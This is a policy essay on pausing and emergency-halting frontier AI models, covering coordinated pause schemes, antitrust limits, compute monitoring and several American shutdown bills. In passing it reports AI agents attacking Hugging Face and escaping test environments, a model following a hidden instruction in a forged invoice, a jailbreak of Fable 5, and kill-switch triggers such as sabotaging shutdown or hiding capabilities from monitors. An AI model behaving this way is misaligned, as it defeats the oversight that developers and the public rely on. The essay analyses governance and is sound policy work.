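| Version | Who tests the models | How rivals learn of a failure | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or an outside body | Developers publish the results | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Agreement | An outside auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
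| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | An outside auditor | The regulator tells them | The regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett see the voluntary version as a stopgap. They doubt that developers would sign a binding agreement, and point out that a company could break one and pay the penalty. They think a shared auditor best balances usefulness against what companies might accept, because it would apply the same tests to everyone and could see the models. But companies may not trust one organization with a decision that could cost them billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett eventually want the law to require pauses, so that a democratic authority is involved, though legislation is slow and companies could lobby to weaken it.

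They also describe several ways the scheme could go wrong. A leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and a company that has fallen behind might do so to catch up. Developers might train their models to pass the tests. They might also improve their methods on small models during the pause, so that capabilities jump when large training runs resume. Some safety techniques make models more capable too, so even honest safety work could have this effect.

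Their reply to the worry that China would catch up has held up less well. In 2023 they expected that pauses would be short, that American chip controls would slow Chinese companies, and that those companies would be less interested in language models because they feared the Chinese government. The third reason is hard to maintain now that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete directly with American ones.

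Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that their scheme was untested, so they had no evidence of its benefits. Events in the summer of 2026 illustrate what the third step would add. OpenAI made the attack on Hugging Face public, but Anthropic's pauses that summer followed incidents with its own models. The scheme's trigger is a failed test of what a model can do, so it would also need a wider trigger to cover an actual attack on an outside company. Alaga and Schuett say that tests of a model's behavior could trigger pauses in the same way.

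### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell. The main rules are Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and section 1 of the American Sherman Act. An agreement to keep new models off the market could closely resemble such a deal, even if the companies made it for safety.

Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not experts in antitrust law, suggest that each company commit to pausing on its own, without discussing it with the others. A company that finds a dangerous capability could warn its rivals without mentioning any plan to pause. They also advise companies not to retaliate against those that don't take part, and warn that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defense.

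These precautions make the pause much less likely to work. In the example, Alder pauses because it expects Birch to pause, or because it can penalize Birch for continuing. If the companies can't discuss their plans or penalize a violation, Alder has to guess whether Birch will pause.

A shared auditor would help, since it could inform every company without them speaking to one another. But separate contracts with an intermediary do not always avoid antitrust liability. In 2015 an American appeals court held that Apple had broken the Sherman Act by organizing a price-fixing scheme among book publishers, each of which had its own contract with Apple. An auditor that sells no AI would be in a better position than Apple, but it would still have to explain why its contracts do not amount to an agreement among rivals.

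Developers that agree to pause together would face less antitrust risk if the government were involved. Alaga and Schuett suggest using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies that cooperate under it and which the US government used during the Covid-19 pandemic. A law requiring the pause would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because companies that obey a law are not making a deal with one another.

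### General pauses

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, as ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported. The pause would have applied to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The leading developers did not pause. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no test that a developer had to pass before resuming.

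The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a pause with conditions for resuming but no set length. Every member of the United Nations would sign a treaty, and an international agency would approve large training runs and new releases. The treaty would forbid training general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their developers could guarantee safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had over a trillion weights, used more than 10²⁵ calculations in training, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Developers have already passed GPT-4, so in 2026 the treaty would stop all frontier training. PauseAI accepts that no one may ever solve the problem of controlling such systems, in which case the pause would become permanent.

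In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Both conditions are hard to measure, and the statement did not specify who would decide whether they were met. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures on the statement.

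One objection to calls for a general pause is that they mean little until someone specifies what must stop, who has agreed to stop, and how anyone could check that they had. Without monitoring, a company could announce a pause but continue training and only delay a release.

Training compute is a workable criterion for a pause because it can be measured, and the EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations for stricter rules. Companies that won't stop first can still promise to stop if the others do, which commits them to little until everyone has made the same promise. The real gap in 2023 was monitoring, but that is a reason to develop it, and a pause that is impossible to check today may be possible to check in a few years.

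On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took roughly this position in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They say that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down. They do not ask for a pause, though a general pause would need those tools first. The Decoder points out that the signatories disagree among themselves.

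### Amodei's plan and the response

One signatory, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he did not want them to stop training. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He wrote that another year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

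This is a good argument for using time well, but it understates what a pause in 2023 could have achieved. Governments could have used the time to build the monitoring they still lack.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some banking supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, but conceded that some useful coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to work on voluntary standards while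 legislation was pending.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also accept embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the general idea but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about incidents during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face attack. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

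The same month, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing. The letter may put more pressure on companies, but it can't protect them from federal competition law.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed a slowdown. An equal slowdown tends to preserve the leader's advantage, and Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may be sincere, but the potential benefit to his company is a good reason to have someone outside the industry set the limits.

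Amodei moved some way toward that position on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and outlined a law for frontier developers. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. The law would also let authorities block the training or release of a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power, but he proposed no specific thresholds and described Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

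Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the first argument only applies to a pause that China does not join, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody. He also says Amodei does not explain why he believes safe development is possible. The reply is fair, because if Amodei would also reject a pause that every rival joined, competition cannot be his only objection. By contrast, Representative Greg Casar argues that slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

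### What outsiders could check

Large training runs are probably the easiest activity to detect, because they need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" based on this fact. An international register would track chips from the factory to the data center, sellers would have to identify their customers, and auditors would inspect records of how customers used the chips.

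Earlier proposals included two possible thresholds, a total of 10²⁵ calculations for a training run and a speed of 10²⁰ calculations per second for a group of connected chips. A group running at that speed would reach the total in about 28 hours, so an inspector who visited once a month could miss an entire run unless the chips or the data center kept reliable records.

Some of their proposed controls would be built into the chips. A chip might stop after a fixed number of calculations, need a new license to continue, or connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips. These controls could prevent a forbidden run rather than just reveal it, but Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all are ready. A pause in the near future would have to rely more on registers, inspections, electricity records and whistleblowers.

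Any fixed limit also becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the limit regularly, using broad tests of capability. For example, if a new model matched last year's best with half the calculations, the experts might halve the limit.

They reject tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because a test can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to look for. This is a weakness in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but a limit on computing power stops harmless models along with dangerous ones and allows any dangerous model small enough to stay under it.

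Outsiders can verify test results by repeating the tests if the developer gives them the same model it intends to release. To check that the models match, Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights before and after release. But the fingerprint changes whenever the developer updates the model, so each update might need new tests.

Much of a developer's other work leaves little trace outside the company. Researchers can develop better training methods in small experiments, or just by thinking. A data center serving customers may look much the same from outside as one running reinforcement learning, because in both cases models produce enormous amounts of text. Amodei's waiting period would be especially hard to check, because an engineer could ask the new model for advice and apply it to the next one. The exemption for safety work makes this harder still, since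 the same advice may improve both safety and capability.

Embedded evaluators could examine records of such conversations and interview staff. But thezvi reports that companies have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Outsiders in China would probably get even less access, so an international pause would depend mainly on chips and data centers.

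### Halting one model or a whole class

Most of Alaga and Schuett's scheme also works for a halt on a single model. One developer can test its model, stop it if it fails, investigate, and restart it when it passes a stricter test. This requires no agreement with rivals, so it avoids the problem with competition law. The scheme becomes a halt on a class of models only at the third step, when the other developers stop too.

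Limits on computing power are suitable only for pausing a whole class of AI systems. They can stop a training run before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, but they are of little use once a particular system has gone wrong. The bank's agent would pay forged invoices no matter how much computation was used to train its model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a ban on new large training runs would not have stopped them.

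Amodei's waiting period combines features of both. It would apply to every frontier developer, which reduces the disadvantage of being the only one to wait. But it would begin separately for each model, stop only one use of that model, and end after a set number of days unless an agency extended it. An extension for Alder's model alone would put Alder behind Birch again, so the agency would need a reason specific to that model.

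## American proposals for an emergency shutdown power

In June 2026 no American statute clearly let an official halt an AI model because it was dangerous, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export rules against Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, later said Congress could respond to the government's disputes with Anthropic by increasing its oversight, passing new legislation or waiting for the courts, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* (2026). Waiting for the courts would not settle the limits of the export rules, because the customer that sued over the June order had already dropped its case.

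Members of Congress, Anthropic and California have proposed laws that would create an emergency shutdown power, but none was in force in early December 2026.

The proposals differ most in when a judge becomes involved. American law requires a court's approval for some emergency halts, such as those at dangerous workplaces, and lets officials order others themselves. Requiring approval first leaves a dangerous model running while officials wait for the judge's decision, but if officials can act first, a mistaken order can keep a safe model switched off until the company gets a hearing.

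Anthropic's draft law would require a judge's approval before officials could act. California's recommendations and the AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act first and let the company challenge the action in court immediately. The FRONTIER Act would also let an official act first but would keep most challenges out of court for weeks.

### Anthropic's draft law

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal law, the AEGIS Act, among members of Congress. To stop a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to order a suspension. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, no other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

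The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The power would therefore not cover a model that gave thousands of people harmful medical advice.

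The word "imminent" narrows the power further. If tests showed that a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the danger would be foreseeable, but the government might struggle to show that it was imminent without knowing of anyone who planned to make one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere supported a wider power. Days before Lutnick's letter in June, he wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment finds "to present unacceptable risks", as Rozenshtein quotes him. His November proposal, based on capability thresholds, was also wider.

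Critics consider the thresholds high. Business Today notes that none of the recent incidents involving AI agents caused casualties or damage on this scale. A small incident could still be relevant, because the draft's test is what a model is about to do, and a small incident can warn of a large one. But the government would have to prove that connection to a judge, and it may not have the evidence until late.

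Some of that evidence would come from independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. AI companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but evaluators would still want to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

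Critics also object that Anthropic, which the law would regulate, wrote the draft. Anthropic had lost two products to a government order four months earlier, and the draft would make such an order harder to obtain. But that experience also gave Anthropic a legitimate reason to want a judge involved. It says officials offered it only spoken evidence in June. Under the draft, they would have had to present their case to someone outside the administration. That protection would help Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic. The thresholds and the payment of evaluators deserve more suspicion, because in both cases the draft takes the option that is easier for AI companies and protects the public less.

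Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The article also says Anthropic's position on state laws is contradictory, because the draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though Anthropic said in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Anthropic could reply that its draft is the strong federal law it meant. The strength of that reply depends on the thresholds for government action, since a law that lets the government act only when a catastrophe is imminent leaves a lot for states to do.

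Requiring a judge's approval first would also delay a halt. The delay may be short, since federal judges can sign a restraining order within hours, but an agent attacking hospital networks could do great damage in an afternoon. In such a case the judge would probably hear only the government's side and accept most of it. The main benefit would be making officials write down their evidence and swear to it before the halt began.

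### California's recommendations

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. In September 2026, after AI agents broke out of several test environments, he ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' November report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", recommends that developers show they can shut down their models and that the state gain the power to order a shutdown.

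Under a California proposal, state officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would stay in effect during a court challenge, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and cancel the order once the imminent danger passed. CalMatters describes the power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

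The report's proposals would also give officials earlier warning by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, compared with 15 days now. The state might assign evaluators to companies itself, so that evaluators would not depend on the companies for their next job. A separate power would let California limit the use of AI to design more advanced AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

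A developer could argue that a shutdown order violates the First Amendment's free speech protections. People use chatbots to write and find information, and a shutdown stops all of this at once. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court promptly and prove its case, and may block a film only briefly before a judge rules. California's plan would instead leave it to the developer to go to court.

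The state could reply that it was stopping a dangerous product, whatever opinions the product expressed. This argument is good if the model is attacking computer networks, since freedom of speech does not include a right to break into a hospital's systems. It is weaker if the danger lies in what the model tells people, such as how to make a pathogen, because the order then depends on the content of the answers. Courts have also not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that they were. An order that blocked only the dangerous answers would be easier to defend than one that shut down the whole chatbot, so the rule on least restrictive measures would also help the state in court.

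Officials could also misuse the power to punish a critic or to win an unrelated concession. CalMatters notes that many people expect Newsom to run for president, and that California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same week Newsom released the report. The requirement for compelling evidence should protect a company from a baseless order, because a judge can suspend one. It protects less against threats, because a company that gives in to avoid an order never goes to court.

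After every shutdown, California's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance, which should improve later decisions. But the office is part of the governor's administration, so it is a poor choice to investigate whether the administration abused its power. An inquiry by the legislature or an independent auditor would be more credible.

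### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. The bill would give emergency shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It would require companies to be able to stop their systems, cut off users' access and suspend individual accounts. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

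The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It covers a company only if the company offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new laboratory with a very capable model but no customers would therefore fall outside the law. The Secretary would have to update both definitions every year and could use an update to close this gap.

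Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a mechanism for monitoring it or shutting it down.
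- The system escaped control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires harm, and the fourth is very broad. Suppose one of the forged invoices in the invented case contains a hidden instruction, and the bank's agent follows it and pays a criminal a few thousand euros. The agent has pursued a goal that neither the bank nor the developer intended, so the Secretary might be able to send the developer an order over that payment. The bill requires a proportionate response, which should rule out a complete shutdown here.

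Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to prepare a series of milder measures. A company could make the system answer more slowly, give it less computing power, disable one capability, or move users to a backup or an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues described similar measures in 2023, and the bill uses their term, "deployment corrections". After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify compliance, for instance by inspecting the company's premises. Preserving the weights would allow the company to restore the model after the halt.

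The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults, and during "other structured testing". This exclusion is sensible because companies might avoid looking for dangerous behavior if finding it could lead to a shutdown. Lieu's text is dated July 13. Eight days later, OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* describes. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the attack was part of it, and the government could reply that a test is no longer structured once the agents have left the test environment. Congress should therefore limit the exclusion to behavior that stays inside the test environment.

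A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would fail. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days.

The bill sets no maximum length for an order, no condition for restarting the system, and no duty to lift the order when the danger has passed. A company that repaired its system in the second week would have missed the deadline for reconsideration and might have to ask the court to rule on a fault it had already fixed. These are the bill's most serious omissions, and they would repeat the main fault of Lutnick's letter.

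Under the bill, a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. But it would not be penalized for a violation caused by a technical defect if it corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would give a company whose kill switch failed during an emergency a month to repair it without paying a fine. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, so the Secretary might not learn of an emergency for two weeks.

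### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set out in advance how a halt begins and ends. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had joined Lieu in asking Lutnick what would end the June halt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes it as mainly a transparency law with "a big stick attached".

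Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The thresholds, the same as in Anthropic's draft, are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident would have to involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Because the bill covers internal use, it could apply to an unreleased prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

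An order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger leaves no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The department must hold it and decide within 30 days. It must show the developer all the information it relied on and demonstrate that adequate evidence supports the order.
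3. The provisional order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the decision on the hearing if that comes sooner.
4. To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order with a full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

A developer that requests a hearing on the first day can therefore limit the provisional order to 37 days. The developer can also apply at any time to have the order lifted and must receive an answer within 14 days.

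Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift all or part of an order when the developer has met the criteria or when that part is no longer needed. This works much like California's rule on least restrictive measures. If an order took a whole chatbot offline because the chatbot could attack computer networks, the developer could apply the next day to restore everything except its ability to analyze code.

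The bill would also bar the Secretary from following one provisional order with another on substantially the same activity unless the facts were materially different. This would prevent the kind of replacement the Department of the Interior made in 2010, when it issued a second, equivalent drilling moratorium. Unless an order provided otherwise, it would cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on that model's outputs.

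The weakest part of the bill is its limit on judicial review. No court could suspend or review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. In the meantime, the department that issued the order would hold the hearing on it. If the Secretary lifted the order after 44 days without making it final, no court could ever review the evidence for it outside a constitutional challenge.

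This restriction does not make the halt any faster, because the order already takes effect on delivery and the bill separately provides that a lawsuit does not suspend it. The restriction only protects the Secretary from a judge who looks at the evidence early and finds it inadequate. When deciding whether to suspend an order, a judge can consider the risk supporters might raise, that a dangerous model could be wrongly restarted before the department had finished its analysis. California's plan relies on judges to do so.

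After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would have to set a timetable within 10 days, but could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to 10 years in prison.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. An emergency shutdown order does not obviously belong to any of these areas, so California might keep its power to halt a model but lose the audits and reports it would use to decide when to do so.

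### Status in December 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act had gained cosponsors from both parties by October 5, and PolicyRisk listed no roll-call vote on it. Neither it nor the FRONTIER Act had become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

Anthropic's AEGIS Act was a draft that a member of Congress would still have to introduce. The News International reported in October that senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risks, but its report did not describe any shutdown power in the bill.

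California's recommendations were not binding, and from December 7 legislators could propose bills based on them. Newsom leaves office in January, so his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

### The June order under each proposal

The Atlantic Council, a think tank, recommends in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* that the law define which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a problem must be, how much notice a company receives, and how it can appeal. Lutnick's June order followed no published rule on these points. The table applies each proposal to the publicly known facts of that order, assuming both models were large enough for the law to cover.

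| Proposal | Could the halt have begun? | Who would have ordered it | How fast | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Probably not, unless the government had stronger evidence than it made public | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Hours or days | As long as the judge ordered |
| California's report | Doubtful, because officials would need compelling evidence | State officials | At once | Until the imminent danger passed or a judge suspended the order |
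| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | The Secretary of Homeland Security | At once | No set limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, provisionally | The Secretary of Commerce | At once | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to connect the jailbreak to an imminent disaster. According to the public evidence, Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to find minor software flaws that other models could also find. The department's unpublished evaluation might have been more alarming, and a judge could have read it in private.

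Asking a judge first need not have delayed the halt much. About a day passed between Amazon's reported warning and Lutnick's letter, so the department could have gone to court on Friday morning, while officials were talking to Amodei. The department would also have had to start the case itself. In June it was left to Anthropic to sue, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts that the company chose to cooperate with the government instead. A company may avoid court because it needs the government's goodwill, so a right to sue protects it less than a rule that the government must persuade a judge first.

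California's officials might not have known about the jailbreak, since Amazon took its warning to Washington. If they had known, they would have had to consider blocking only Fable 5's analysis of code, or keeping Mythos 5 available to approved organizations. They might still have justified taking Fable 5 offline for a few days, because someone had just bypassed its blocks. Anthropic could have asked a court to suspend the order immediately, and the state would have had to defend its evidence within days.

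Lieu and Moran cited the events of June 12 when they announced the AI Kill Switch Act, but their bill would not clearly have authorized the halt. Amazon's researchers were probably doing the kind of testing that the bill excludes, and the model did what they asked. The government would have had a better case if a group linked to China had also used the jailbreak, as some officials reportedly suspected, because the group's goals would not have been ones that Anthropic intended. But all of the bill's examples of losing control involve a system acting against its instructions or controls, so a court might decide that the definition does not cover misuse by people.

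Lutnick could have acted on the same day under the FRONTIER Act, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. But he would have had to tell Anthropic on June 12 what would end the halt, describe any repair that would suffice, and inform Congress by June 15. If Anthropic had applied to have the order lifted the day after it was issued, he would have had to answer by June 27, three days before he actually lifted the controls.

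The FRONTIER Act would also have given him less power to bargain for promises about future models, because he would have had to lift the order once Fable 5 no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not Anthropic had agreed to anything else.

For a final order, he would have needed a full finding, and the comparison with other models would have mattered more. The bill counts a model's help with a cyberweapon only if that help is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that anyone could get the same help from Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model it had tested. But another clause excludes public information only if it is available from a source other than an AI model. The government could have cited that clause to argue that a model's help still counts when another chatbot offers the same help. Congress should settle this point, because a new model's abilities usually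 overlap with those of models already on sale.

The actual halt ended after 18 days, before the department would have had to decide on a hearing and long before a provisional order would have expired. No court reviewed the evidence in June, and none would have under the FRONTIER Act.

Lutnick might also have avoided the act. The act would forbid any official, including the president, from using other means to restrict a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But his letter relied partly on the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, which he could have claimed was a different reason. Anthropic could have sued at once to have the letter declared unenforceable, citing David Sacks's comparison to a working cyber weapon. The result would have depended on whether the judge thought catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the government's reason.

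Congress could let an official's order take effect immediately but expire after 72 hours unless a judge confirmed it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had the weekend to prepare its evidence in June, and the halt would have ended on the evening of Monday, June 15, if the department had failed to persuade a judge. Anthropic would have lost at most three days of business to a mistaken order, and the public would have been protected in the meantime if the danger was real.

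## What the cases show about when to halt, how widely and for how long

The table compares nine halts on AI systems by their seven parts. Scope means what stopped in practice, which was sometimes more than the order required.

| Halt | Who decided | Trigger | Scope | Speed | Length | Review | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The data protection authority | A data leak and wider privacy faults | All of ChatGPT in Italy | 10 days after the leak | About four weeks; no end date after the board confirmed it | The authority's own board, within a month | Seven published conditions |
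| Cruise in California, 2023 | The motor vehicle department | An injury and an incomplete video | Cars without a safety driver | 22 days after the accident | No end date; never lifted | A hearing, if Cruise asked for one | Correct the faults to the department's satisfaction |
| Grok's training in Ireland, 2024 | X, under pressure in court | Training on users' posts without enough safeguards | Three months of European posts | The morning after the hearing | Until a September hearing, then permanent | The High Court | None |
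| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | The communications regulator | Illegal sexual images | The whole chatbot in Malaysia | 8 days after the first notice | 12 days; no end date | Talks with the regulator | "Effective safeguards" |
| Comet on Amazon, 2026 | A federal judge | An agent entered accounts against Amazon's wishes | One agent on part of one website | Four months after Amazon sued | Until the case ended, but put on hold almost at once | An appeals court, which canceled it | None |
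| Grok's undressing function, 2026 | A judge in Amsterdam | Images of people undressed without consent | One function | Under three months after its release | Provisional | An appeal or a full trial | Permission from the person pictured |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The Commerce Secretary | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Both models, worldwide | About a day after Amazon's warning | 18 days; no end date | Almost none | None published |
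| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | OpenAI | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | The same day | 11 days | None outside the company | OpenAI's own tests and repairs |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training, 2026 | Anthropic | Models broke into real systems during tests | The riskier practice tasks | Not disclosed | Several weeks | None outside the company | A new monitor and some manual review |

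OpenAI acted fastest because its staff could see the fault and didn't need permission to act. The Commerce Department was the fastest public authority. Amazon waited longest, but courts can act quickly in urgent cases. X stopped training on the disputed posts the morning after an Irish judge first heard about them.

Most of the narrow halts came out of court cases. A claimant has to tell the judge which act to forbid, and the argument gives both sides time to describe it. The Commerce Department, by contrast, wrote a rule in a day, and Anthropic could obey it only by switching off two models. Agencies can also order narrow halts. California's agency let Cruise keep its cars with safety drivers on the road, but by then it had studied the full video for eleven days. Knowing the system well does not always lead to a narrow halt. OpenAI stopped nearly all work on its most capable models in September,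 presumably because finding one gap in its barriers led it to suspect others.

Only Italy's authority published in advance a list of conditions that outsiders could check. OpenAI described its tests and repairs three weeks after it restarted.

None of the nine halts ended because it reached an expiry date. Only the Italian order and X's promise had an expiry date from the start, and most of the others lasted until someone chose to end them. These are well-known cases and not a representative sample, so quiet halts that went smoothly are probably missing.

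### The cost of being wrong

A halt can be a mistake, and so can a decision not to halt. American judges face the same problem when someone asks for a preliminary injunction before the facts are clear. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued that they should try to minimize the harm from mistakes. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a federal appeals court decision, turned this idea into a formula. The judge should grant the injunction only if

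P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

- P is the probability that the plaintiff, who wants the injunction, will win at trial.
- Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses.
- Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge agrees.

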